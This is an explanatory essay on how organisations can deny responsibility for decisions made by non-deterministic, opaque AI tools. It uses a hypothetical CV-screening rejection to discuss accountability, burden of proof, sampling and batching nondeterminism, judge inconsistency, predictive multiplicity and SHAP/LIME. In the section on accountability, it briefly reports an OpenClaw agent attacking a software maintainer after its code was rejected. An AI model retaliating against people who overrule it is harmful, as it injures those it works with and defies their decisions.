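# Plausible deniability and non-deterministic AI: explaining single decisions and allocating the burden of proof

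## What does it mean to deny responsibility for an AI decision?

An actor has plausible deniability when it can credibly disclaim responsibility because the evidence that would tie it to the outcome is missing or ambiguous. The term comes from American covert operations during the Cold War. It also applies to companies and public bodies that let machine-learning systems (programs that extract patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote) sort job applications or decide on loans. Many of these systems are non-deterministic, which means the same system can return different outputs for what looks like the same input. Many are also opaque, so people cannot tell how they got from input to output. An organisation that uses such a system can answer a complaint by calling the output a fluke or by saying that no one can explain it, and the person complaining often has no way to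 check.

### Where the term comes from

The US National Security Council wrote plausible deniability into policy on 18 June 1948. In directive NSC 10/2, quoted in the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Covert Actions and Counter-Insurgency Programs*, it told the CIA to plan secret operations so that outsiders would see no sign of American responsibility and the government could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility" if one came to light. This deniability had to be planned in advance, and it was aimed at foreigners.

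In November 1975, a U.S. Senate committee investigating assassination plots reported that officials had stretched the doctrine of plausible deniability to mask decisions of the President and senior staff. Subordinates left their superiors half-informed so that the superiors could truthfully deny knowledge, and everyone talked in euphemisms. These practices obscured the evidence so much that, even after a long investigation, the committee could not establish whether any president had authorised the plots. The system of denial might have hidden a president's order, or lines of authority might have been so loose that the agency acted without one. The committee held that, in either case, each president bore ultimate responsibility for his subordinates.

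With AI, evidence can be missing without anyone having planned it. A company may be unable to account for an output because its supplier deletes logs after a month, because the supplier has since replaced the model, or because the model picks its words partly at random. An outsider usually cannot tell whether someone arranged for a record to be missing, which is a new form of the difficulty the Senate committee faced. In a middle case, an organisation discovers a gap by accident and leaves it because it is convenient.

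### One refusal, three answers

In a hypothetical case, a woman applies for a job as a payroll clerk. The employer screens applicants with a tool rented from a vendor, which runs on another firm's language model. The tool sends the model her CV, the job description and the vendor's instructions, and the model returns a score out of 100 and a one-line comment. The employer has set the tool to reject anyone who scores below 60. She scores 54 and receives an automatic rejection email the same night. Regulators would call the vendor a provider, since it develops the AI system or puts it on the market, and the employer a deployer, since it uses the system to make or support decisions. The applicant suspects that the tool marked her down for an eighteen-month gap in her CV, when she was seriously ill, and writes to the employer to ask whether it did.

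The employer might reply, "We cannot get the same output again," "We cannot say why it came out that way," or "Nobody here decided this." A real letter would probably combine all three, and they would seem to support one another. But they are separate claims, and different evidence bears on each.

Whether the model will produce the same output again is a technical question, and someone can test it by running the same CV and instructions through the same version of the model many times and comparing the scores. If the score is 54 every time, the employer's claim is false. The test is possible only if somebody has kept the inputs and the model.

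The claim "we cannot say why the AI made this decision" is about knowledge, and whether it is true depends on who "we" are. The employer may know nothing about the model while the vendor knows a fair amount. Assessing the claim requires finding out what each firm knows, what it could learn with reasonable effort, and whether the employer ever asked.

The evidence of whether anybody decided is in contracts, purchase approvals and settings, which record who chose the tool, who typed in the number 60 and who had the power to overrule a rejection. No experiment on the model could settle the question. Kroll (2020) points out in *Accountability in Computer Systems* that makers of software and AI tools often disclaim liability, so a firm using a tool may have no control over its behaviour and no recourse against its maker. The employer can then blame the vendor, while the vendor relies on the disclaimer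 in its terms of service.

The claims are also independent, since one can be true when another is false. Kroll notes that the random choices in a lottery must by design not be repeatable, yet the selection rule is simple to understand. If the employer had drawn names from a hat, it could never repeat the draw, but it could fully explain the refusal by saying that her name was not drawn, and it would plainly have decided to use a hat. Conversely, an engineer can run a neural network under fixed conditions and get the same answer every time without knowing what in the input produced it.

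Kroll uses the first Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself shortly after launch in June 1996, as an example of a failure that people could repeat and explain but that no one in particular owned. Its software tried to fit a number into a format too small to hold it, which crashed the backup copy first and then, almost immediately, the active copy running the same computation. Investigators traced the whole chain of events, but nobody held any individual or any part of the development team directly responsible, because programmers, designers, testers and managers could each have caught the fault and each had looked only at their own part. Engineers and ethicists call this the problem of many hands. Kroll adds that the European Space Agency was certainly still responsible. An organisation can have done something that no single person in it did, so an employer who says "nobody here decided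 this" is relying on the reader to conclude, wrongly, that the organisation didn't decide it either.

### Reproduction, explanation and justification

If the employer withdrew all of this and offered to help, the applicant could ask for reproduction (getting the same output again), explanation (saying what produced it) or justification (showing that it was a proper decision). She probably wants justification. Müller (2025) argues in *Deep opacity in AI* that when a bank's computer rejects a credit card application and the customer asks why, the customer wants reasons that would make the rejection acceptable, not just a cause.

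A medical example from Kroll shows that explaining a score does not necessarily justify using it. Researchers built a machine-learning system to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and it rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Doctors objected that asthma makes pneumonia much more dangerous. The hospital had a rule of sending every pneumonia patient with asthma straight to intensive care, where close attention kept more of them alive. This fully explained the low scores, but it also showed that no doctor should use them to decide who could safely go home. Similarly, if the applicant learned that the model had deducted ten points for her illness, she would have an explanation, but giving it to her would leave the employer worse off.

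Reproducing a result shows even less. If the tool returns 54 a thousand times in a row, that proves it is consistent, but the result may still be unfair.

One objection is that human recruiters cannot fully explain why they turned someone down either. Some philosophers, including John Zerilli and his colleagues, have argued that critics therefore hold machines to a double standard. Müller grants that human abilities here are "not too impressive", but replies that nobody is asking for full transparency. People ask for as much justification as the stakes require, which is very little for a restaurant recommendation and a great deal for a court judgment. Kroll makes a compatible point about bureaucracies. A map of the neurons firing in an official's head would be useless to everyone, so officials give a selective account at a useful level of detail, which others can assess. On this view, the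 employer owes the applicant a reason for turning her down, not an account of the model's internals, and if it chose a method that cannot supply a reason, it has to justify that choice. The double-standard argument has force against anyone who demands more of the tool than of the recruiter it replaced, but it does not help an employer who can offer no reason at all.

### Opaque to whom?

"We cannot say why" covers several situations. In a 2016 article that much of the later literature starts from, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, where a company or state knows how its system works but does not disclose it. The second is lack of expertise, where the information is available but the people who need it cannot read code or statistics. The third is the complexity of the model itself. A model with a vast number of interacting parameters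 does not compute its output in steps that a person could follow, so even the specialists who built it may be unable to explain its decisions.

The applicant may face all of these obstacles at once, and each calls for a different remedy. The vendor's instructions to the model are secret but written in ordinary English, so a court order would be enough to let her read them. If she obtained the vendor's test results, she might need a statistician to interpret them. Even with a court order and a statistician, she may be unable to find out how the language model internally processed her eighteen-month gap.

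Müller classifies opacity by who knows, or could find out, how a decision was made. Opacity is "shallow" when only the affected person cannot see how the decision came about and the institution could find out if it wanted to, as when a bank says only that "the system has decided". In "standard" opacity, the experts do not know either. In "deep" opacity, experts could not possibly know, even with their best efforts. A company has an incentive to present shallow opacity as deep, and it can do so easily because "we cannot say why" fits both. It is therefore worth asking what the company has done to find out.

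### Answering to someone

Whether these replies amount to avoiding responsibility depends on what the employer owed. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) gives the standard definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may face consequences if those answers are bad. Bovens requires the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is only providing information. The consequences need not be formal penalties, since an ombudsman who cannot fine anyone may still get a wrong put right.

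Under this definition, publishing information is not enough for accountability. The employer could describe its screening tool fully on its website and still be accountable to nobody, because no particular forum would be questioning it about this applicant and it would face no consequences for a bad answer.

Each of the employer's three replies damages a different part of this relationship. If no one can reproduce an output, the forum has too few facts to examine, and if no one can explain it, the forum has facts but nobody who can answer questions about them. "Nobody here decided this" goes further by denying that there is an actor to question. It is also the weakest of the three replies, because people can be accountable without being to blame. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, takes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum the point that people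 can have to answer for what a subordinate, a pet or a piece of technology did, even when they did nothing wrong themselves.

Lechterman also warns that a party can be accountable to one group but not to another. The World Bank is closely accountable to the governments that authorise it and hardly at all to the people its decisions affect. Similarly, the vendor in the example may report to the employer every month under a detailed contract, but this doesn't give the applicant a right to ask the vendor anything.

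In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability impossible, however hard anyone tries, because no one in them is able to answer for what happens. They drew up 20 such conditions from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, and found 17 of them in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent attacked a software maintainer after its proposed code was rejected, and the person running the agent could not be identified. The argument fits that incident much better than it fits the job applicant's case, because her employer sent the email and has a name, an address and a bank account. Nguyen and colleagues allow that accountability can become possible once the arrangement changes, and in her case the change may be as small as a rule that the employer must keep a log.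 Their observation that some actors benefit from these conditions and don't want to end them does apply to her case.

### When there is no evidence either way

Suppose, finally, that the applicant sues, claiming that the tool marked her down because of her illness. The court must decide whether it did, even though perhaps nobody knows. The law handles this through the burden of proof, which determines who must bring evidence on a point and who loses if the point stays unproved.

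Lawyers in English-speaking countries divide the burden of proof in two. The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence that a reasonable judge or jury could find in one's favour. A party who fails to do this loses on that point without any weighing of the two sides. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the judge or jury remains unconvinced after hearing everything. A separate rule, the standard of proof, sets how convinced they must be. 4BC's *Re B (Children)*, a barristers' note on a leading English judgment, summarises the standard in ordinary civil cases as whether the fact more probably happened than not.

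In the 2008 child-protection case *In re B (Children)*, Lord Hoffmann explained in the House of Lords that a court cannot find that something might have happened. The law allows only two values, 0 and 1, and if the party with the burden of proof fails to discharge it, "the fact is treated as not having happened".

If the judge thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the illness counted against the applicant, the court proceeds as if it certainly did not, because the applicant has the burden of proof. She would also lose the point at exactly 50 per cent, but at 51 she would win it outright. Suppose a log of the model's comment on her CV once existed. If it read "long unexplained absence", it might have raised the judge's estimate to 90 per cent. If it read "no payroll experience", it might have lowered the estimate to 5. Without the log, the estimate stays at 40 per cent and the applicant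 loses the point.

This is why it matters so much who starts with the burden of proof. It usually falls on whoever is asking the court for something. In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), a challenge to a school's plan for a disabled child, the U.S. Supreme Court applied that default because the statute was silent on the point. The Court accepted that the rule has exceptions, but said that decisions placing the entire burden of persuasion on the opposing party from the outset are extremely rare. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, an article on the economics of the question, explains that a plaintiff with the burden loses if there is no evidence that the event occurred, while a defendant with the burden loses if there is no evidence that it did not.

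The legal effect of the employer's "we cannot say why" therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. As long as the applicant has to prove that her illness counted against her, the statement does the employer no harm and may win it the case. If the employer had to prove that the illness played no part, the same statement would nearly concede the case. The effect also depends on which fact is in dispute, since the applicant needs only the email to prove that the employer turned her down.

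## Why can the same case get a different answer?

The employer may well be right that it cannot get the same output again. A score of 54 could become 63 on a second run because the software picks words at random, because a busy server rounds its sums differently from an idle one, or because the vendor has since changed the model. Chance also plays a part before anyone applies for the job, because the developer could have trained a different model that was equally accurate but scored some people differently. Engineers can remove much of this variation, and most of it changes the wording of an answer far more often than the decision.

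### Drawing words at random

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each step the model computes a number, known as a logit, for every token it could write next, and the software turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax formula. For token *i* with logit *z*, at temperature *T*, the probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

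The denominator adds up the same expression for every candidate token, so the probabilities sum to 1. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

Suppose the screening model had only two candidates for its next token, "refuse" with a logit of 2.0 and "approve" with a logit of 1.6. At temperature 1 the two exponentials are 7.39 and 4.95, so the probability of refusal is 7.39 divided by 12.34, or about 60 per cent. At temperature 0.5 both logits double, which widens the gap between them from 0.4 to 0.8, and refusal rises to 69 per cent. At temperature 2 the gap shrinks to 0.2 and refusal falls to 55 per cent. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software simply takes the token with the highest logit, and the model refuses every time.

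The temperature changes how often the model picks the less likely option, but not which option is more likely. If the employer submitted the same application ten times at temperature 1, it should expect about six refusals and four approvals. The employer could truthfully tell a rejected applicant that she had been unlucky, but someone chose that temperature or left it at its default.

The tool in the example writes a comment as well as a score, which gives chance more opportunities to affect the score. Every token the software draws becomes part of the input for the next step. If the model writes the comment first and happens to draw "Long unexplained absence", low scores become more probable than they would have been after "Solid bookkeeping background". An early draw can therefore change the score that decides the case.

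Even this randomness is usually calculated. A computer generates "random" numbers from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes how SGLang, an open-source program for running language models on servers, lets users attach a seed to each request. If someone has kept the seed, running the same input with it again gives the same text, even at temperatures above 0.

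### Sums that depend on how busy the server is

At temperature 0, a language model makes no random draw, so the same input should give the same text every time. But commercial models often return different texts because of the way computers add.

A computer stores these numbers with a limited number of significant digits and rounds after each addition. If it kept only three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 would come to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Because of this rounding, the order of the additions can change the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding in the first step, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He added eight numbers whose true sum is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

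He argues that the order in which a graphics chip's parallel cores finish their work does not explain why language models produce varying texts. Many engineers believe it does, because the chips that run the models would get a different total from run to run if they added the cores' results in whatever order the cores finished. But the routines that produce a model's output do not normally depend on that order, and multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on the same chip gives exactly the same result each time.

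He traces the variation to batching instead. A server processes requests from many customers together to use its chips efficiently, and the arithmetic routines split up long sums differently depending on how many requests are in the batch. On this account, the applicant's score could depend slightly on how many other people were using the same model that night. Someone who could see and repeat the whole batch would get the same results again, but a single customer sees only her own request, so to her the output varies for no visible reason.

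To measure the effect, He asked a large open model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens for each answer. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When He replaced the routines with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

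Queens is part of New York City, so the first split changed the wording but not the fact. Rounding can also change a decision if the leading options are close enough. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran questions 50 times each through several small open models, alongside varying sets of other requests, and recorded the probability of each token, not just the final text. The logits shifted by similar amounts everywhere, but the probabilities moved noticeably only when they were between about 0.1 and 0.9.

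The softmax formula explains the pattern, because with two options the probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits. If rounding widens the gap in the hiring example from 0.4 to 0.5, the probability of refusal at temperature 1 rises from 60 to 62 per cent. If the gap were 5, the same change would raise it only from 99.3 to 99.4 per cent. At temperature 0, a change of 0.1 cannot reverse a gap of 0.4, but it can reverse a gap of 0.05. In a single-token decision, then, rounding can overturn only a near tie. A long answer contains many near ties, and reversing any one of them can change the rest of the text, so Fu and colleagues expect models that give short answers to be less affected.

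### Changes to the model, the instructions and the file

Some differences between runs are not due to chance. The applicant's CV may be unchanged, but if the system around it has changed, the second run is not really the same case.

The most obvious change is to the model. Customers often request a model by a name that always points to its latest version, so a supplier can replace the model without the customer doing anything. For example, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that its main experiments requested a model called "jev-latest" and did not log which version answered. An employer whose vendor did the same could not say which version had rejected the applicant.

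Replacing the model can change outcomes even if the new model is as good as the old one. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of language models as CV screeners, found that the same score means different things in different models. The cut-off scores for the models it tested ranged from 53 to 73 out of 100. If the employer's vendor switched to a model that gives higher scores and nobody adjusted the pass mark of 60, the same CV could go from rejection to interview.

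Rewording the instructions can also change the answer, even when their meaning stays the same. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two OpenAI models repeatedly chose the better of two answers under two sets of instructions with the same meaning. The majority choice over 20 trials differed between the two sets in 5 of 20 comparisons. Because each result was a majority, random variation between runs is unlikely to explain all of these changes.

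Even the layout of a CV can affect the decision. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote CVs for invented candidates, each in several styles, and discarded any version that altered the evidence of competence. They found that models able to identify stronger candidates did not always give the same candidate the same decision when the style changed. When a tool compares candidates with each other, their order can matter too. *Can AI Judge You?* tested four models on pairs of CVs, and all four picked the stronger CV significantly more often when it came second.

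Many tools also look up documents and add them to the model's input. If the screening tool retrieved the employer's hiring guidelines before scoring each CV, an edit to the guidelines would change the model's input even though the applicant had sent the same file. Changing settings such as the temperature can also change the answer for the same file.

All of these changes can make a system look non-deterministic, but someone made each of them at a particular time. A vendor that still has the old model, instructions and documents can run the CV through both versions and see what difference the change made. If it has thrown them away, it can't reproduce the score mainly because of poor record-keeping rather than randomness in the model.

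### How often the decision changes

The eighty different biographies of Feynman show that a model's text can vary, but the applicant cares only whether she passed. The closest evidence on such pass-or-fail decisions comes from research on language models used as "judges", which read a text and return a verdict on it, usually about which of two answers is better. A screening tool does something similar with a CV.

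The highest rates come from models running at temperature 1. Yagubyan had two older OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each, and on average 13.6 per cent of the verdicts differed from the most common verdict for that pair. Roughly a third of the pairs got the same verdict all 50 times, but for more than a quarter, over 20 per cent of the verdicts differed from the most common one. In one case the figure was 56 per cent, which is possible because the models could also declare a tie. At temperature 0, the average fell to 2.8 per cent for one model and 7.9 per cent for the other.

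These figures probably overstate the effect of chance in ordinary use. Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers that were hard to rank, and shuffled which answer came first between trials. One of the two models favoured whichever answer it read first, so some verdicts changed because of the order and not by chance.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested four AI judges ten times on large public test sets, with the model version fixed and the temperature set to 0. Between identical runs, verdicts changed at rates ranging from 0.13 per cent for the most consistent judge to 9.7 per cent for the least consistent. For the main judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate was about 5 per cent overall and about 40 per cent on items where its verdict changed at least once. To check whether order mattered, the study ran comparisons in both orders and found that verdicts changed about equally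 often in each.

Yagubyan counts the verdicts that differ from the majority, while Ayyagari's pilot compares runs in pairs, which gives higher numbers for the same behaviour. If a judge splits 45 to 5 over 50 runs, 10 per cent of its verdicts differ from the majority, but two runs picked at random disagree about 18 per cent of the time. Both studies find that the verdict almost never changes in some cases and changes a great deal in a minority.

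Ayyagari also found that these changes mostly cancel out in the totals. Gemini's verdicts on individual items changed, but no model it was assessing went from beating the reference model to losing to it, or the reverse. The same could easily happen in hiring. If two runs of a screening tool disagree about 5 per cent of applicants, 50 people in every 1,000 get a different answer depending on the run. If about as many of them gain as lose, the pass rate hardly changes, and an employer that looks only at that rate would not notice the disagreements.

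Systems built only to make decisions appear more consistent. A decision model takes a text and a question with fixed answers and returns a probability for each answer, without writing anything. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, sent 50 requests twice to each of five such models on 27 October 2026. Four made the same choice every time, and the fifth did so in 96 per cent of the 47 pairs that could be compared. The probabilities still changed for four of the five models, by 0.7 to 3.9 percentage points on average, but this rarely changed the answer.

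This test is small, so a model that gave the same answer in all 50 pairs could still change its answer in up to about 6 per cent of pairs in the long run. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested more thoroughly, with five passes over the same material, and found that about 3 per cent of one decision model's verdicts changed at least once. In every case that changed, the model's average probability was within 10 points of 50 per cent. In a separate spot check, a judge based on a language model repeated only 71 of 82 verdicts, but it was choosing among several grades, which gave it more ways to change its answer.

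These measurements support the conclusion that a well-configured system usually repeats its decision and that the exceptions are mostly close calls. They do not establish that decision models are always steadier than models that write text, because Subramanian did not rerun the text-writing judges, the tasks differ between studies, and Ayyagari's steadiest judge was an ordinary language model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

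Whether the applicant's 54 was a close call depends on how much the tool's scores normally vary. Yagubyan also asked the two OpenAI models to mark single answers out of 10, and estimated that any one mark could be off by about 1.2 points in either direction. Scaled to a mark out of 100, that would be 12 points, twice the gap between 54 and the pass mark of 60. At temperature 0, or with a steadier model, the variation might be only a point or two, and 54 would then be a reliable fail. The employer cannot know which applies to its own tool unless someone has measured the variation.

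### Equally good models that disagree

Even if the vendor removed all of this variation, so that the tool gave the applicant 54 on every run, her score would still depend partly on chance, because the developer could have ended up with a different model. Many choices made in training have little effect on overall accuracy but can affect particular people. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, divides these choices into intentional ones, conventional ones that developers make out of habit, and arbitrary ones, such as the random seed that sets a model's starting values.

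The statistician Leo Breiman pointed out in 2001 that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The Rashomon set contains all models of a chosen type whose error rate is within a small margin of the best one's. If the best model gets 30 per cent of cases wrong and the margin is one percentage point, the set contains every model of that type that gets at most 31 per cent wrong.

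*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) introduced the term "predictive multiplicity" for when models in this set make conflicting predictions about the same person, and proposed two measures of it. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one model in the set disagrees with the model in use. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the developer switched to a single other model in the set.

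Their smallest example shows that equally accurate rules can disagree about many people. A hundred people fall into four groups of 25, arranged so that no linear rule can classify them all correctly. Four linear rules tie for best, each classifying 75 people correctly and getting a different group wrong. Any two of these rules disagree about 50 people, so discrepancy is 50 per cent. Every person is misclassified by exactly one of the four, so ambiguity is 100 per cent. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer any of them, but the choice decides which 25 people get the wrong answer.

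If two models make yes-or-no predictions and disagree about a person, one of them must be wrong. The share of people they disagree about therefore cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Two models that get 30 and 31 per cent of cases wrong can disagree about at most 61 per cent of people, while two that are each wrong 2 per cent of the time can disagree about at most 4 per cent. Multiplicity is thus potentially worst where prediction is hardest, and predicting how someone will behave is usually hard.

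Marx and colleagues used real records from COMPAS, an American tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. A model only 1 per cent less accurate than the best one gave a different prediction from the best one for more than 17 per cent of people. For 44 per cent of people, the prediction depended on which of the competing models of that accuracy was used.

In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) later found less disagreement when they studied RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. Using records of about 17,500 releases, they built 78 models of similar accuracy and compared their predictions for people released in 2019. They measured agreement with self-consistency, the probability that two models picked at random make the same prediction about a person. If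 seven of ten models predict reoffending and three do not, 24 of the 45 possible pairs agree, so self-consistency is 53 per cent.

Average self-consistency across the 78 models was 91 per cent, and nearly 70 per cent of people got the same prediction from every model, even though the models gave quite different weights to the same facts about a prisoner. The models disagreed mainly about people whose scores were close to the line between the two predictions. Run-to-run noise also changes predictions mostly near that line.

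Besides the different data, at least two things could explain the gap between 44 per cent and roughly 30 per cent. Singh and Castillo required every model to treat demographic groups similarly and to lower a prisoner's risk score for progress in rehabilitation, which ruled out many alternatives. They also compared 78 models that a search had found, whereas Marx and colleagues calculated ambiguity over every linear model in their set. Adding more models to the 78 could not have reduced the share of people whose prediction depends on the choice of model, so roughly 30 per cent is a minimum for the full set that Singh and Castillo searched.

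Both studies used simple scoring formulas. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the seed in neural networks. For each combination of image type and network design, they trained 50 networks to diagnose medical images, changing only the random starting values in the last layer. In their main experiments, statistical tests found no difference in accuracy between the resulting networks, except for two of them. The share of images on which the 50 networks did not all agree ranged from 1.2 per cent for one set of blood-cell images to 50 per cent for one set of breast ultrasounds. For half the images in that ultrasound set, the diagnosis could therefore depend on the random starting values.

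Running the finished tool again will never reveal this kind of chance, because a model from the Rashomon set can give the same answer for years. The applicant cannot find out whether another equally accurate model would have passed her unless someone has trained one.

### Does an arbitrary refusal wrong anyone?

The applicant's rejection can seem arbitrary if an equally good model would have passed her. Researchers disagree about whether this gives her a complaint, and part of the disagreement is about what "arbitrary" means.

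On one view, a decision is arbitrary if it could just as well have gone the other way. Lockfisch and colleagues apply this view to patients, whose treatment should depend on their own scans and not on the choice of network. Kathleen Creel, a philosopher, and Deborah Hellman, a legal scholar, use a narrower definition. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which Creel co-wrote, summarises it this way: a model is arbitrary only if it fails to serve the decision-maker's purposes. If an employer wants to find competent clerks, any model in the Rashomon set does that about as well as any other, so none of them is arbitrary by this definition, even though the employer had no particular reason to choose the one it did.

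Creel and Hellman do see a wrong, but they attribute it to scale. A person turned down by one employer for a poor reason can apply elsewhere, but if many employers use the same model, it may reject her everywhere for the same reason and shut her out of a whole line of work. They suggest that decision-makers pick at random from equally good models, so that the same people do not lose every time.

Some decisions should therefore be more random. The case for a lottery is strongest when there are more qualified people than places. Jain and colleagues point out that there are over 3.2 million ways to choose 10 people from 25 qualified applicants, all equally good for the employer. Always choosing the ten with the highest predicted scores treats tiny differences as meaningful and favours the same people each time, whereas a lottery gives every qualified applicant a chance.

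But the researchers also doubt that choosing among models at random would be enough. All the models in a Rashomon set learn from similar data, and if that data makes some group of qualified people look risky, every model may reject them. If every equally accurate model marked down people with long gaps in their CVs, for example, choosing one at random would not help them. A lottery among the qualified candidates might help, if the employer had some other way of telling who was qualified.

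Singh and Castillo note that randomisation is unpopular with those involved, and propose instead to give each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the equally good models produces. They argue that doubt should favour the accused. In their test, this cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as likely to reoffend from an average of 43 per cent for single models to 28 per cent, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17 to 31 per cent. Under a similar rule in hiring, an employer would interview anyone whom at least one good model would pass. Extra interviews are much less harmful than a crime, although the principle has less force where a refusal is not a punishment.

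None of these arguments helps an employer that says its refusal was a fluke, because to defend the result as a lottery, it would have to show that it had meant to hold one. A lottery is fair because someone has decided who may enter, what each person's chances are and how the draw works. Ganesh and colleagues use the word "randomness" only for this kind of deliberate, controlled chance. The noise in a screening tool is neither deliberate nor controlled. At temperature 1, the applicant may have had a 40 per cent chance of passing while someone slightly less qualified had 45 per cent, and nobody at the employer chose or knew those odds.

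### How much of the variation is an engineering choice?

A vendor can prevent the random draw of words from changing the answer by setting the temperature to 0, or by keeping it higher and fixing the seed. Anyone who controls the server can also avoid most of the differences in arithmetic, but the model then runs more slowly. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab produced 1,000 short texts in 26 seconds with the usual software and in 42 seconds with routines whose results do not depend on the batch size. LMSYS later reduced the average slowdown to about 34 per cent. It recommends the setting mainly for debugging and reproducing results, and its version did not yet cover models that send each token to a few specialised parts of a larger network, such as the one in the Feynman test.

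Taking a third longer is a serious drawback for a service that answers millions of people while they wait. It matters little for a screening tool that sends its rejections the same night, because nobody is waiting for each score. The more likely obstacle is that the model belongs to another firm, which may not offer the vendor a reproducible setting. Neither the employer nor the vendor can then get identical outputs on demand, but they did choose a supplier that cannot provide them. They could also have the model score each CV several times and take the majority verdict, at several times the cost. In Yagubyan's tests, a single verdict matched the majority of 50 verdicts about 87 per cent of the time, and the majority of 11 matched it 95 per cent of the time.

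Customers can partly control version changes. An employer can insist on a fixed version and refuse silent updates, but only while the supplier keeps that version running. Ayyagari planned to compare two versions of one Gemini model but had to drop the comparison when the older version became unavailable on the platform during the study.

Predictive multiplicity is different, because no setting removes it. When two models fit the data equally well, the developer has to choose between them on other grounds. The developer can still find out whom the choice affects by training several models and comparing their answers. They can then combine those answers or send disputed cases to a person. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, tested this approach on tasks that included fine-tuned language models. Small groups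 of models let far fewer wrong predictions through unchecked than a single model did, and sent only moderately more cases to human review. The researchers warn that models can agree and still all be wrong.

If the applicant's case is a near tie, a tool at temperature 0 gives her the same result every time, whereas sampling at least gives her a chance of the other result. Repeatability still matters, because it lets someone check what the tool did. When an employer says the score cannot be reproduced, someone could usually have set up the system to reproduce it, and the drawbacks would have been small for a tool that reads CVs overnight.

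## Why is it hard to say what produced one particular output?

Suppose the vendor removes every source of variation, so that the applicant's CV scores 54 on every run. An engineer with a copy of the model could then write out a complete and correct list of the multiplications and additions that turn the CV into a 54. But the list would run to billions of steps, and none would be labelled "employment gap". The applicant wants to know whether her employment gap lowered her score, and answering her requires a summary of the calculation. The available methods of summarising it measure slightly different things, so whoever explains the score has some choice about what to tell her.

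A vendor can avoid the problem by using a model simple enough to read. If the tool added three points for each year of payroll work and took off half a point for each month out of work, anyone could check the sum. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, favour such models where developers can build them, but point out that a simple model that performs as well as a complex one can be hard to find and sometimes may not exist. This is especially difficult for images and for text such as CVs. Most explanation methods therefore keep the complex model and examine how its output changes when the input is changed.

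### Splitting the score among the facts

Feature attribution methods estimate how much each feature, meaning a fact about a person, contributed to the output. The two best known are LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, and SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017.

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a person's data, runs the model on all of them and fits a linear formula to the results. The explanation consists of the formula's coefficients, one for each feature. A coefficient of −0.5 for months out of work would mean that, for people very like this applicant, each extra month goes with a score half a point lower. Babic and colleagues compare the formula to a tangent, a straight line that touches a curve at one point but cannot follow it everywhere. The formula for one refused borrower will therefore differ from the formula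 for the next. Babic and colleagues call such an explanation a rationalisation, because the bank did not use either formula to make its decisions.

SHAP adapts a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for dividing a joint payoff fairly. Babic and colleagues illustrate it with a shared taxi. If Alice, who has the better passenger rating, books first, her ride costs $10 and adding Bob costs another $10. If Bob books first, his ride costs $15 and adding Alice costs $5. Averaged over the two orders, Alice's share is $7.50 and Bob's is $12.50. SHAP treats the features as the passengers and the model's output as the fare. For a set *N* of *n* features, the share of feature *i* is

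$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *v(S)* is the model's average output when it has only the features in the set *S*. The bracketed term is how much adding feature *i* changes that average, and the fraction weights each change so that every order of adding the features counts equally.

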